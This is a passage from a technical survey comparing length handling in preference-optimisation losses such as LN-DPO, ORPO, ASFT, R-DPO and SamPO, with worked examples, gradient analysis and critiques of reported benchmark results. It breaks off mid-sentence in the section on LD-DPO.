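This is weak evidence that averaging helped, because LN-DPO had six runs and DPO only one. The LN-DPO runs with the same learning rate and number of epochs as DPO scored between 46.8 and 55.7, against 55.2 for DPO. The best LN-DPO run trained for one epoch and scored 3.9 points higher than an otherwise identical run with three epochs, but there was no one-epoch DPO run to compare it with.

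The strength of the penalty also differed. Huang and colleagues count an average of about 250 tokens per response in a common version of UltraFeedback. At that length, the four values of β in the three-epoch runs at the higher learning rate are equivalent to 0.008, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 when log-probabilities are summed over tokens, all below the 0.1 used for DPO. The score rose with each increase in β, so part of the difference between these runs and DPO may come from their weaker penalty.

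Later models kept the loss and often the same β. Djuhera and colleagues, who took their training settings from the papers on each model, list β = 5 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 but 0.5 for the 1-billion-parameter version. For responses of 250 tokens, 0.5 is equivalent to a β of 0.002 on summed log-probabilities. He, Yen and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, used LN-DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write only what a given list of claims supports. They also addressed length in the data by pairing a response based on the full list with a usually shorter one based on a reduced list. Either can be the chosen response, depending on which list is in the prompt.

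The most recent example is a small mathematics model from the company Paradigma. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used LN-DPO with β = 5 for a short stage of 140 updates, each on 128 pairs, between distillation from a larger model and reinforcement learning. Their reason is that a summed margin grows with the number of tokens, so when two responses differ in length, the gap between their rewards partly reflects length rather than quality. They say that averaging removes this bias, which is true if the policy's changes are spread evenly over the tokens.

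Their preference pairs come from the data for Olmo 3, another open model from the Allen Institute. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, both with written-out reasoning. This follows *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which found that a model can learn from the difference between two weak models. The average score of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model rose from 57.2 to 63.4 after preference training on answers from a 3-billion-parameter model paired with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The chosen answer in such pairs is often longer.

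Long reasoning also makes a summed score hard to use. If the log-ratio averaged 0.01 per token over a 5,000-token response, the sum would be 50 and the implicit reward at β = 0.1 would be 5. This tiny change per token would be enough to drive the pair's loss close to zero. A smaller β would prevent this at one length, but Prignano and colleagues allowed sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. The averaged score stays in a similar range across these lengths. Prignano and colleagues did not compare averaging with summed DPO. After this stage, their model scored higher on three of seven mathematics benchmarks and lower on four.

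### Two ablations with mixed results

Najafi and Fyshe (2025) tested averaging in MMPO, the loss they proposed in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*. In a 360-million-parameter model, averaging raised the mean accuracy on ten general language benchmarks but did not significantly improve the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. That win rate adjusts for length, so it would not reflect much of the benefit if averaging mainly made answers shorter.

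Both versions in the MMPO ablation used a β of 0.05, but β has a different role in MMPO. MMPO scores a response by adding a reference term to the policy's log-probability. β scales the reference model's log-probability, but the code then rescales all reference terms in the batch to lie between 0 and 1, which cancels most of β's effect. In the worked pair, the policy's summed log-probabilities differ by 70, so a reference term of at most 1 has little effect. The per-token averages differ by only 0.2, so the reference term can outweigh that difference. The ablation therefore changed the balance between policy and reference model as well as the treatment of length, and retuning β could not have restored that balance. Its results are weak evidence about LN-DPO, which averages a log-ratio.

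Huang and colleagues' ablation is closer to LN-DPO. Their loss weights each token's log-ratio by the model's attention to that token when prompted to judge the two responses. The weights in a response add up to 1, and the loss multiplies them by the response's length to keep the scale of DPO. The ablation leaves out this factor, which gives a weighted average of the log-ratios. Huang and colleagues tested both versions on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

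| | AlpacaEval, controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.0 | 44.7 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| Weighted sum | 60.8 | 58.3 | 7.19 | 52.1 |
| Weighted average | 62.0 | 55.7 | 6.79 | 44.6 |

Averaging lowered the Arena-Hard score by 7.5 points and the MT-Bench score by 0.4. A badly scaled β probably did not cause the drop, because the new value was close to what the conversion formula gives, though Huang and colleagues report only this value. They suggest that the averaged loss does worse because it maximises reward per token rather than the total reward of the response. The ratio derived above supports the claim that the loss maximises reward per token, but they did not test whether this causes the lower scores.

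Shorter answers could also explain part of the result. Standard Arena-Hard and MT-Bench scores are not adjusted for length, so a model that stops padding its answers can lose points on both. The AlpacaEval results fit this explanation, since the raw win rate fell while the length-controlled rate rose, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The comparison does not include answer lengths, which would help separate the effect of shorter answers from that of worse ones.

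### How varying lengths distort summed margins

Khorasani and colleagues studied data in which annotators also state how strongly they prefer one response. Their loss uses this strength to set a margin m for each pair, and divides by a scale q for each prompt:

−log σ( (β · Δ − m) / q )

Here Δ is the difference between the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. A larger q flattens the loss, making it less sensitive when a pair misses its margin. To account for prompts on which preferences are uncertain, a small network predicts q from the prompt. The network is trained on how far the margins of several pilot models fall above or below m.

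Summed log-ratios can distort this network's fit. Khorasani and colleagues prove that when two prompts have the same mean response length, required margin and difference per token, the fit gives a larger q to the prompt whose response lengths vary more. Suppose m is 1.5 for both prompts, and β · Δ is 1.5 for a pair of 200-token responses.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response in two equally common pairs | 100 and 300 | 180 and 220 |
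| Summed margin, β · Δ | 0.75 and 2.25 | 1.35 and 1.65 |
| Summed margin minus m | −0.75 and +0.75 | −0.15 and +0.15 |
| Averaged margin minus m | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The logistic loss is convex, so falling short of the margin by 0.75 raises the loss more than exceeding it by 0.75 lowers it. Raising q from 1 to 2 reduces the average loss for prompt A from 0.76 to 0.71, so the fit treats A as the more uncertain prompt, although only its lengths vary more. With averaged log-ratios, both prompts get q = 1.

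Plain DPO has no q to distort, but its logits still vary with length. Without the margin, the two pairs for prompt A would have logits of 0.75 and 2.25 and gradient weights of 0.32 and 0.10, even though their difference per token is the same. The proof also assumes that this difference does not depend on length. If the difference came from a fixed number of tokens, the summed margins would stay constant as length changed, and the averaged ones would vary.

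In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B on HelpSteer3, a dataset that includes preference strengths, averaging helped most when combined with the learned scale. The table gives win rates against an ordinary DPO model on two sets of prompts, as judged by a reward model.

| | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summed, q = 1 | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Averaged, q = 1 | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Summed, learned q | 59.4% | 55.8% |
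| Averaged, learned q | 68.0% | 65.3% |

With q fixed at 1, averaging raised the win rate by 3.9 and 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. With the learned scale, the gains were 8.6 and 9.5 points, and they did not come simply from longer answers, since the answers became about 4 to 5% shorter. This agrees with the theory, in which summed log-ratios distort the learned scale. Khorasani and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed. They also chose the averaged version partly on its results for the 400 prompts, so the figures for the 800 prompts are more reliable.

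## Contrasting the odds of two responses (ORPO)

SimPO and length-normalised DPO normally follow supervised fine-tuning. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) combines the two stages by training a base model directly on preference pairs, with a loss that adds a comparison of the two responses to the usual fine-tuning term. Like SimPO, it averages over tokens and has no reference model.

### Fine-tuning on chosen answers also raises rejected ones

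In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) first fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses from HH, and tracked the log-probabilities of both responses in each pair. The rejected responses became more probable along with the chosen ones, and sometimes became the more probable of the two.

Their explanation is that the fine-tuning loss has no term that penalises rejected responses. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of the alternatives at the same position, but once the rejected response diverges from the chosen one, its tokens follow a different text, which the loss does not cover. The model learns from the chosen responses how an assistant writes in a dialogue, and the rejected responses are mostly written in the same way.

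A base model has to learn the format of a reply before it can write good ones, so the joint rise is not a fault in itself. But fine-tuning opens no reliable gap between the probabilities of the two responses. An older technique, unlikelihood training, penalises a model for giving high probability to unwanted tokens, such as words it has just used. Hong and colleagues wanted a similar penalty for a whole rejected response, without having to list the unwanted tokens.

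### Building the loss

ORPO starts from the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp( (1/|y|) · log π_θ(y | x) )

It turns this into odds, p / (1 − p), and puts the logarithm of the ratio of the two odds into the logistic loss:

L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ) )

The full loss adds this term, with weight λ, to the fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

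L_ORPO = −log p(y_w | x) + λ · L_OR

The table gives the values for the worked pair.

| | Chosen (y_w) | Rejected (y_l) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.2 |
| Geometric mean, p | 0.407 | 0.333 | |
| Odds | 0.685 | 0.499 | |
| Log odds | −0.378 | −0.695 | 0.317 |

The odds-ratio loss is −log σ(0.317), or 0.547, and the fine-tuning term is 0.9. At λ = 0.1, which Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B, the total loss is 0.955. As with SimPO, doubling the lengths of both responses changes none of these numbers.

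Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO needs two forward passes per pair of responses, while DPO needs four because it also runs both responses through the reference model. The saving in training time is proportionally smaller, because both methods need the same backward pass through the policy and DPO can do its reference passes in advance.

### Why the odds need an averaged probability

The probability of a whole response is so small that its odds are practically the same number. Without averaging, the log odds ratio for the worked pair would therefore be −70, the same as the gap in summed log-probability, and the loss would be 70 instead of 0.547.

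Descriptions of ORPO do not always make this clear. *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives the odds ratio as π(y_j | x) / π(y_k | x), which is the ratio of the two probabilities. Implementing that formula with whole-response probabilities would produce a summed loss without a reference model, which has the length bias described earlier.

Hong and colleagues' explanation of the odds is also misleading. They write that odds of k mean the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to. That would be true if the odds were calculated from the probability of the whole response, but the chosen response in the worked pair has odds of 0.685 and a probability of about 10^−78. ORPO's odds describe a typical token in the response, and are best treated as a rescaling of the response's average log-probability.

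### The gradient

The effect of this rescaling is easiest to see in the gradient. As a function of log p, the log odds are log p − log(1 − p), and the derivative with respect to log p is

1 + p / (1 − p) = 1 / (1 − p)

The chain rule then gives

∇L_OR = −δ · [ ∇ log p(y_w | x) / (1 − p_w) − ∇ log p(y_l | x) / (1 − p_l) ]

where p_w and p_l are short for the two geometric means and δ = 1 / (1 + odds_w / odds_l). The factor δ weights the pair as the corresponding factors in DPO and SimPO do, and is 0.42 for the worked pair. (Hong and colleagues print the gradient without the leading minus sign, because their derivation differentiates log σ instead of −log σ. Gorbatovski and colleagues include the sign.)

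The factor 1 / (1 − p) distinguishes ORPO. It grows with the response's likelihood p, from 1.1 at p = 0.1 to 1.7 at p = 0.407 and 10 at p = 0.9. Hong and colleagues reverse this when they write that the factor amplifies the gradient when the likelihood is low. They get the direction right in their next sentence, where they write that it speeds up learning of the chosen responses as their likelihood increases.

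The gradient stays bounded as p_w approaches 1 because δ shrinks as the factor grows. The table shows the combined weights on ∇ log p for the two responses when p_l stays at 0.333. The last column is for a loss that compares the log-probabilities directly, with β = 1 and no target margin, and so weights both equally.

| p_w | Odds: pull on chosen | Odds: push on rejected | Probabilities: pull and push |
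|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.407 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

With odds, the pull on the chosen response weakens as that response becomes more probable, but only because of δ. The push on the rejected response weakens much faster. Once the chosen response is probable, the odds-ratio term mainly raises its probability further and hardly suppresses the rejected one. This makes likelihood displacement less of a risk than with a loss that weights both responses equally.

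The fine-tuning term adds a constant pull of 1 on the chosen response. For the worked pair at λ = 0.1, the total pull on the chosen response is therefore 1.07, while the push on the rejected one is only 0.06. In this setting ORPO is ordinary fine-tuning with a slight correction, which fits Hong and colleagues' view that a minor penalty is enough. Like SimPO, ORPO spreads each response's weight evenly over its tokens.

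### Whether odds are milder than probabilities

Hong and colleagues chose odds because they expected a plain probability ratio to suppress rejected responses too harshly, which could damage a model that is still learning the domain. To illustrate the difference, they drew 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and compared the two log ratios. The log odds ratio had a standard deviation of about 2.6, compared with 1.4 for the log probability ratio. The same pair of probabilities produces a larger margin under odds, so the loss becomes small at a smaller gap between them than it would with a probability ratio.

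The worked pair confirms this for β = 1. Suppose training continues until the logit reaches 2, where the loss is 0.13. The table shows how far one response would have to move if the other stayed fixed.

| Score in the loss | p_l needed, with p_w at 0.407 | p_w needed, with p_l at 0.333 |
|---|---|---|
| Log odds | 0.085 | 0.79 |
| Log-probability, β = 1 | 0.055 | not possible |
| Log-probability, β = 2 | 0.150 | 0.90 |

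The second column of numbers is a better argument for odds than the first. A probability cannot exceed 1, so raising the chosen response's probability can increase the log probability ratio to at most log(1/0.333), or 1.1. To increase the ratio further, training has to lower the rejected response's probability. Odds have no upper limit, so a policy can reach any margin just by making the chosen response more probable.

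But the first column shows that mildness also depends on β. At β = 2, a usual value for SimPO, the probability ratio reaches the same logit with the rejected response at 0.150, so it suppresses that response less than the odds do. Hong and colleagues' illustration includes only β = 0.2 and β = 1 for the probability ratio. (SimPO's target margin works in the other direction, since it asks for a larger gap.)

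Their experiment has the same limitation. They trained on UltraFeedback with each ratio, using the same hyperparameters. With the probability ratio, the average per-token log-probability of rejected responses quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to a typical token probability under 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit. The result supports the claim for those settings, but a different β or λ might also have limited the drop with the probability ratio. The ablation also has no benchmark scores, so it does not show that the stronger suppression made the answers worse.

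### ORPO as a relative of SimPO

*RainbowPO* makes the connection between the two scores exact. It proves an upper bound on the odds-ratio loss:

L_OR ≤ −log σ( (1 / (1 − p_l)) · [ (1/|y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) ] )

The right-hand side is the SimPO loss with γ = 0 and a separate β for each pair, equal to 1 / (1 − p_l). For the worked pair, β is 1.5, which gives a logit of 0.300 instead of the true 0.317 and a loss of 0.554 instead of 0.547. The gap between the two losses shrinks with the square of the difference in average log-probability, so the bound is tight for pairs whose responses are about equally probable.

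The proof in *RainbowPO* assumes that the chosen response has the higher average, but the bound holds without that assumption. The log odds are a convex function of log p, because their slope, 1 / (1 − p), increases with p. A convex function lies on or above its tangent everywhere, and the bound is the tangent at p_l.

The implied β is low compared with the values used in SimPO, and it changes during training. It is 2 when the rejected response has a geometric mean token probability of 0.5, and approaches 1 as training makes that response less probable. Unlike SimPO, which has two constants to tune, the odds-ratio term has none, so the developer cannot adjust its scale. Compared with SimPO, ORPO thus mostly adds the fine-tuning term.

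The bound also means that what averaging does and does not achieve in SimPO largely applies to ORPO.

### The original results

Hong and colleagues tested ORPO on several base models, using only UltraFeedback as training data. They reported raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates because the length-controlled version did not yet exist.

| Base model | Training | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | SFT | 0.11% |
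| Phi-2 | SFT, then DPO | 0.78% |
| Phi-2 | ORPO | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 7B | ORPO | 9.44% |
| Mistral 7B | Zephyr β (SFT, then DPO) | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO, cleaned data | 12.20% |

At the time, these were strong results for models of this size trained in one stage. They are less informative as a comparison of losses, because Meta's chat model and Zephyr had different training data, and the lead of 1.2 points over Zephyr is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4.

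The DPO baseline that Hong and colleagues trained themselves was weak. On Phi-2 it won less than 1% of comparisons, and on Llama 2 its outputs were too poor to evaluate. DPO's learning rate was 5 × 10^−6, at least five times as high as in any of Gorbatovski and colleagues' best DPO runs, and its evaluation loss was usually rising by the third epoch. For ORPO, Hong and colleagues trained these two models for up to ten epochs and chose the best checkpoint by evaluation loss. The large gap between ORPO and DPO on Phi-2 is therefore probably due more to the training settings than to the losses.

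Another comparison used OPT models of three sizes, with a reward model as the judge. The table shows how often ORPO's answers beat those of the other methods.

| Model and data | Against SFT | Against DPO | Against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M, HH | 84.0% | 41.7% | 66.1% |
| OPT-350M, HH | 82.7% | 49.4% | 79.4% |
| OPT-1.3B, HH | 78.0% | 70.9% | 65.9% |
| OPT-125M, UltraFeedback | 73.2% | 48.8% | 71.4% |
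| OPT-350M, UltraFeedback | 80.5% | 50.5% | 85.8% |
| OPT-1.3B, UltraFeedback | 69.4% | 57.8% | 65.7% |

ORPO beat SFT and PPO in every comparison but clearly beat DPO only with the largest model. Hong and colleagues interpret this as an advantage that increases with scale, but three small models are weak evidence of a trend. The reward model used as the judge was trained on the same preference data, and such models often favour longer answers. The comparison does not include answer lengths, so length may have contributed to some of these wins.

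Hong and colleagues repeated their OPT-350M experiment with ORPO at λ = 1. In the training curves, the chosen responses became about as probable as under plain fine-tuning, while the rejected ones became less probable, a gap that did not appear with fine-tuning alone. On Mistral 7B at the same λ, however, the chosen responses lost probability too.

ORPO models also gave more uniform answers to the same prompt than DPO models did. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For Phi-2, the average was 0.89 with ORPO and 0.80 with DPO. Answers to different prompts were less alike with ORPO (0.52 against 0.60), which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model follows each instruction more closely. Llama 2 showed differences in the same direction, but the comparison used the DPO model whose outputs were too poor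 to evaluate.

### The likelihood term inside the odds ratio

The fine-tuning term may be unnecessary, because the odds-ratio term already rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. Gorbatovski and colleagues show this by rewriting the loss. The logistic function of the log odds ratio is odds_w / (odds_w + odds_l), and multiplying out the fractions gives

σ(log odds ratio) = p_w(1 − p_l) / ( p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) )

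Taking the negative logarithm splits the loss into three terms:

L_OR = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l) + log( p_w(1 − p_l) + p_l(1 − p_w) )

For the worked pair these are 0.900, 0.405 and −0.758, which add up to 0.547. The first term is the fine-tuning loss. The second is an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected response, the kind of penalty Hong and colleagues set out to generalise.

The first two terms alone are the preference part of another method, Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ASFT*, score each response separately instead of comparing the two:

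L_align = −log σ(log odds_w) − log σ(−log odds_l) = −log p_w − log(1 − p_l)

The second form follows because the logistic function undoes the log odds and returns the probability. The result is the ordinary loss of a classifier trained to label the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0. Like ORPO, ASFT adds a fine-tuning term. It depends on averaging even more than ORPO, because with whole-response probabilities −log(1 − p_l) would be about 10^−48 for the worked pair, leaving effectively no penalty on the rejected response.

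ORPO's third term is never positive, because its argument is at most 1, so the ASFT loss is at least as large as the ORPO loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that minimising ASFT also minimises ORPO, but before the minimum is reached, the two losses can favour different changes to the model. If p_w is 0.1 and p_l is 0.001, the odds-ratio loss is only 0.009, because the chosen response is much more likely than the rejected one. The ASFT loss is 2.3, nearly all of it from the low probability of the chosen response. The ASFT loss is small only when that probability is high, whereas the odds-ratio loss is small whenever the chosen response has a large enough lead.

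Wang, Sun and colleagues see the absolute target as an advantage. They argue that losses based on Bradley-Terry lower the probability of the rejected response faster than they raise that of the chosen one. In ASFT, the gradient with respect to log p_w has a constant magnitude of 1. The gradient with respect to log p_l has a magnitude equal to the odds of the rejected response (0.499 in the worked pair), so it shrinks as that response becomes less probable. They report that ASFT outperformed both DPO and ORPO, but later tests, described below, did not confirm this.

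The example with p_w = 0.1 also weakens the argument that the fine-tuning term is redundant. The odds-ratio loss contains −log p_w, but its third term cancels part of the resulting pull on the chosen response. In the worked pair this pull is 0.71 instead of 1, and it approaches zero as the rejected response becomes very improbable. The likelihood term is also not specific to odds, since a SimPO loss with β = 1 and γ = 0 equals −log p_w + log(p_w + p_l). Experiments are needed to determine whether the separate fine-tuning term helps.

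### One stage or two

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. Some runs started from the base model, as Hong and colleagues intended, and others from a model fine-tuned for one epoch on UltraFeedback's chosen responses. All preference training used UltraFeedback pairs. The table gives win rates in percent, with a standard error of 0.4 to 0.9 for the controlled ones.

| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
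|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SFT | 6.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Base | ORPO | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| Base | ASFT | 14.5 | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuned | ASFT | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Fine-tuned | ORPO without the fine-tuning term | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| Fine-tuned | ASFT without the fine-tuning term | 16.4 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| Fine-tuned | DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

One-stage ORPO performed much better than fine-tuning alone but much worse than DPO. The odds-ratio term on its own, applied after separate fine-tuning, matched DPO on the controlled win rate but scored slightly worse on the other two measures.

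The separate fine-tuning stage did not produce this improvement on its own. In the fourth row, starting from a fine-tuned model while keeping the full ORPO loss gave a win rate of 13.4%, no better than starting from the base model. The win rate rose only when the researchers also removed the fine-tuning term from the preference stage.

Redundancy cannot explain this, since a merely redundant term would do no harm. A likelier reason is that the fine-tuning term's weight never shrinks. Once the log odds ratio of a pair reaches 2, δ is only 0.12, while the fine-tuning term still has a weight of 1 on the chosen response. Late in training, most of the gradient therefore comes from imitating the chosen answers, and little from distinguishing good answers from bad. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did find that λ = 1, the largest value they tried, worked best for the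 one-stage runs, so a larger value might have narrowed the gap.

Two results in *RainbowPO* agree with theirs. First, adding a fine-tuning term to length-normalised DPO lowered the controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 44.3% to 39.9% with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, but by only about one point with Llama 3 70B as judge. Second, one epoch of ORPO in its original form left the same model's win rate unchanged at 22.9%. The model had already been extensively fine-tuned, so it had little to gain from a term that makes it imitate UltraFeedback's answers.

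The separate fine-tuning stage need not be large. Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat (about 208,000 dialogues), then applied each preference loss. With 5% to 10% of the data (roughly 10,000 to 20,000 dialogues), the methods reached at least 95% of the scores they achieved with all of it. With less data, DPO did better than ORPO, perhaps because the reference model limits how far a poorly trained policy can move. In an earlier version of the paper, they note that no loss applied directly to the base model matched the best result with full fine-tuning.

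ORPO's main attraction was that it removed a training stage, but these experiments suggest that doing so lowers quality. One-stage training may still make sense when the budget allows only a single run, but a developer who starts from a fine-tuned model has little reason to keep the fine-tuning term.

### Adding a scale to the odds

Without its fine-tuning term, ORPO has no λ that matters, and nothing controls how large a margin the loss asks for. Gorbatovski and colleagues therefore multiplied the log odds by a factor β, as in the other losses:

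L_OR,β = −log σ( β · log( odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ) )

At β = 1 this is the original term. For a single pair, β changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. Its effect comes from how it weights pairs against each other. A small β lets pairs that the policy already ranks correctly keep their influence for longer. (Some software uses the name "beta" for ORPO's λ, which is a different quantity.)

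Tuning β raised ORPO's controlled win rate on Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points to 28.3%, close to DPO's 26.8%. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7 points. ASFT gained more, 8.3 and 43.4 points respectively, but stayed behind ORPO in both cases.

In these experiments and two others on chat and summarisation, the best β for ORPO was between 0.2 and 0.7. On mathematics problems, with Qwen 2.5 models, it was 0.001 and 0.005, so small that every pair keeps almost the same weight throughout training. All of these values make the loss less mild than the original. At β = 0.5, the worked pair needs a log odds ratio of 4 to reach a logit of 2. With p_w at 0.407, the rejected response's probability must fall to 0.012, compared with 0.085 in the original loss. Hong and colleagues had argued for a mild loss for a model that was still learning its domain,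 but a stronger contrast worked better for models that had already been fine-tuned.

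## Penalising, subsampling or discounting extra tokens (R-DPO, SamPO, LD-DPO)

R-DPO, SamPO and LD-DPO correct DPO for length but keep its reference model and its sum over tokens. R-DPO is meant for preference labels that favour longer responses, and it penalises the policy for every token. SamPO samples the same number of tokens from both responses, because the DPO loss otherwise sums more terms for the longer one. LD-DPO gives less weight to the tokens in the longer response that go beyond the length of the shorter one.

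### R-DPO: a charge for every token

Park and colleagues start from DPO's objective and subtract α for each token the policy writes:

maximise E[r(x, y) − α|y|] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here r is still the reward behind the labels, including anything raters give for length. The derivation of DPO works as before with r − α|y| in place of r, and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x) + α|y|

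In the Bradley-Terry difference the Z(x) terms cancel again, but the lengths remain:

L_R-DPO = −log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) + α(|y_w| − |y_l|) )

The new term raises the logit when the chosen response is longer because it represents the part of the label that length already explains, which leaves less for the policy to learn. The term does not depend on θ, so it affects the gradient only through the pair's weight. In the worked pair, α = 0.01 raises the logit from 1.5 to 2.5, and the weight falls from 0.18 to 0.08. If the chosen response had 100 tokens and the rejected one 200, with the same changes per token, the logit would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the weight would rise to 0.38.

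Choosing α means assuming how strongly raters prefer longer answers. At α = 0.01, a 100-token difference between two equally good answers changes the reward by 1, so raters would pick the longer one 73% of the time. If their real preference is weaker, the penalty overcorrects. In the earlier example, raters preferred 100 extra tokens by 51 to 49, and the reference model's answers averaged 80 tokens. There, α = 0.0004 would cancel the bias exactly, while α = 0.01 with β = 0.1 would make the optimal policy's answers average about 10 tokens. Values as large as 0.01 are usable only because training stops well short of the optimum.

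Park and colleagues tested the penalty on the Pythia 2.8B models whose answers had doubled in length under plain DPO. With the penalty, answers were only slightly longer than the SFT model's. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant.

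The gains are larger when models are compared at matched length. Penalised models trained with a low β wrote answers about as long as those of models trained with β = 0.5, but their win rates were close to 20 points higher on HH and 15 points higher on TL;DR. A high β also keeps DPO's answers short, but it limits everything else the policy could learn. At the same length, the penalised models moved further from the reference model. Length and KL divergence were only weakly correlated across runs, so length and distance from the reference model can be controlled separately.

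On HH, plain DPO peaked early, whereas the penalised run kept improving for two epochs. It ended with a higher win rate, responses just over half as long, and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Anyone who copies α from the paper should check it against their own response lengths. For TL;DR, the paper gives 0.05 in one place and 0.2 and 0.5 in another. At 0.5, a ten-token difference would add 5 to the logit, so 0.05 seems more plausible.

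### SamPO: equally many tokens from both responses

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, by Lu, Li and colleagues, argues that DPO would depend on length even if the labels were unbiased. When the chosen response is longer, its extra terms inflate the margin. When the rejected response is longer, its terms dominate. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO learns more from pairs with a long chosen response, but this is only partly right because an inflated margin also lowers the pair's weight.

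Their experiment is more convincing than their argument. They trained Tulu 2 13B, an open SFT model, separately on two subsets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the chosen response was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks with checkable answers. The SFT model scored 49.7 before this training.

| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
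|---|---|---|
| Chosen response longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen response shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All of UltraFeedback | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO damaged the model when trained on the subset where the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count, the score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. DPO and SamPO used the same labels, so the difference between DPO's 40.6 and SamPO's 49.7 must come from the loss. One likely cause of the damage is that the long rejected responses contribute most of the gradient terms, so training mainly makes text less probable. SamPO prevented the damage but did not improve on the SFT model on this subset.

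SamPO takes the length of the shorter response, T = min(|y_w|, |y_l|), draws T token positions at random from each response, and adds up the log-ratios at those positions only:

L_SamPO = −log σ( β Σ_{t ∈ S_w} log-ratio_t(y_w) − β Σ_{t ∈ S_l} log-ratio_t(y_l) )

S_w and S_l are the two sets of T positions. The model still processes both responses in full, so every token keeps its context. The shorter response keeps all its tokens. Each training step draws a new sample.

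In the worked pair, T is 100. The rejected response's log-ratio stays at −5, while the chosen response's log-ratio averages +5 over many draws instead of +10. The margin is then 10, the logit 1.0 and the loss 0.31.

Averaged over draws, SamPO's logit equals LN-DPO's with a coefficient of β · T, which here is 0.1 · 100 = 10. SamPO therefore balances the two responses within a pair, but a pair of long responses still gets a larger margin than a pair of short ones. Doubling both lengths in the worked pair would double the logit to 2.0.

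On UltraFeedback, Lu and colleagues compared SamPO with several other losses, including R-DPO with α = 0.01 and a loss that averaged the log-ratios and multiplied the averages by the mean length of the two responses.

| | Tulu 2 13B: benchmarks | Controlled win rate | Tokens | Llama 3 8B Instruct: benchmarks | Controlled win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 49.7 | 10.0% | 262 | 61.1 | 22.9% | 421 |
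| DPO | 52.8 | 15.0% | 372 | 62.8 | 23.2% | 422 |
| R-DPO | 52.6 | 13.4% | 250 | 61.8 | 27.4% | 377 |
| SamPO | 53.0 | 17.6% | 339 | 64.2 | 32.0% | 375 |
| Averaged and rescaled | 52.4 | 14.5% | 283 | | | |

The win rates and lengths are from AlpacaEval 2. SamPO had the best win rate on both models, with answers 9% and 11% shorter than DPO's. But on Tulu its answers were still 29% longer than before preference training, while R-DPO removed all the extra length.

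On Pythia 2.8B, SamPO beat the SFT model in 83% of comparisons on HH with answers averaging 113 tokens, while DPO won 74% with answers averaging 250. On TL;DR, SamPO won 66% and DPO 61%, but SamPO's summaries were longer (70 tokens against 54). Generation stopped at 256 tokens, so many of the DPO and R-DPO answers on HH were probably cut off. R-DPO's averaged 246 tokens, which seems to contradict Park and colleagues, but because of the cutoff the comparison cannot show how much the penalty shortened them.

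Lu and colleagues also had people judge versions of a 72-billion-parameter model on reading comprehension, reasoning and role-play. On average, the judges found 78% of answers acceptable from the model trained with SamPO, 72% from the one trained with DPO and 70% from the SFT model.

### LD-DPO: a discount on the tail

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, trace the problem to the low probability of long responses. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the two response probabilities and find that the sizes of the derivatives have the ratio

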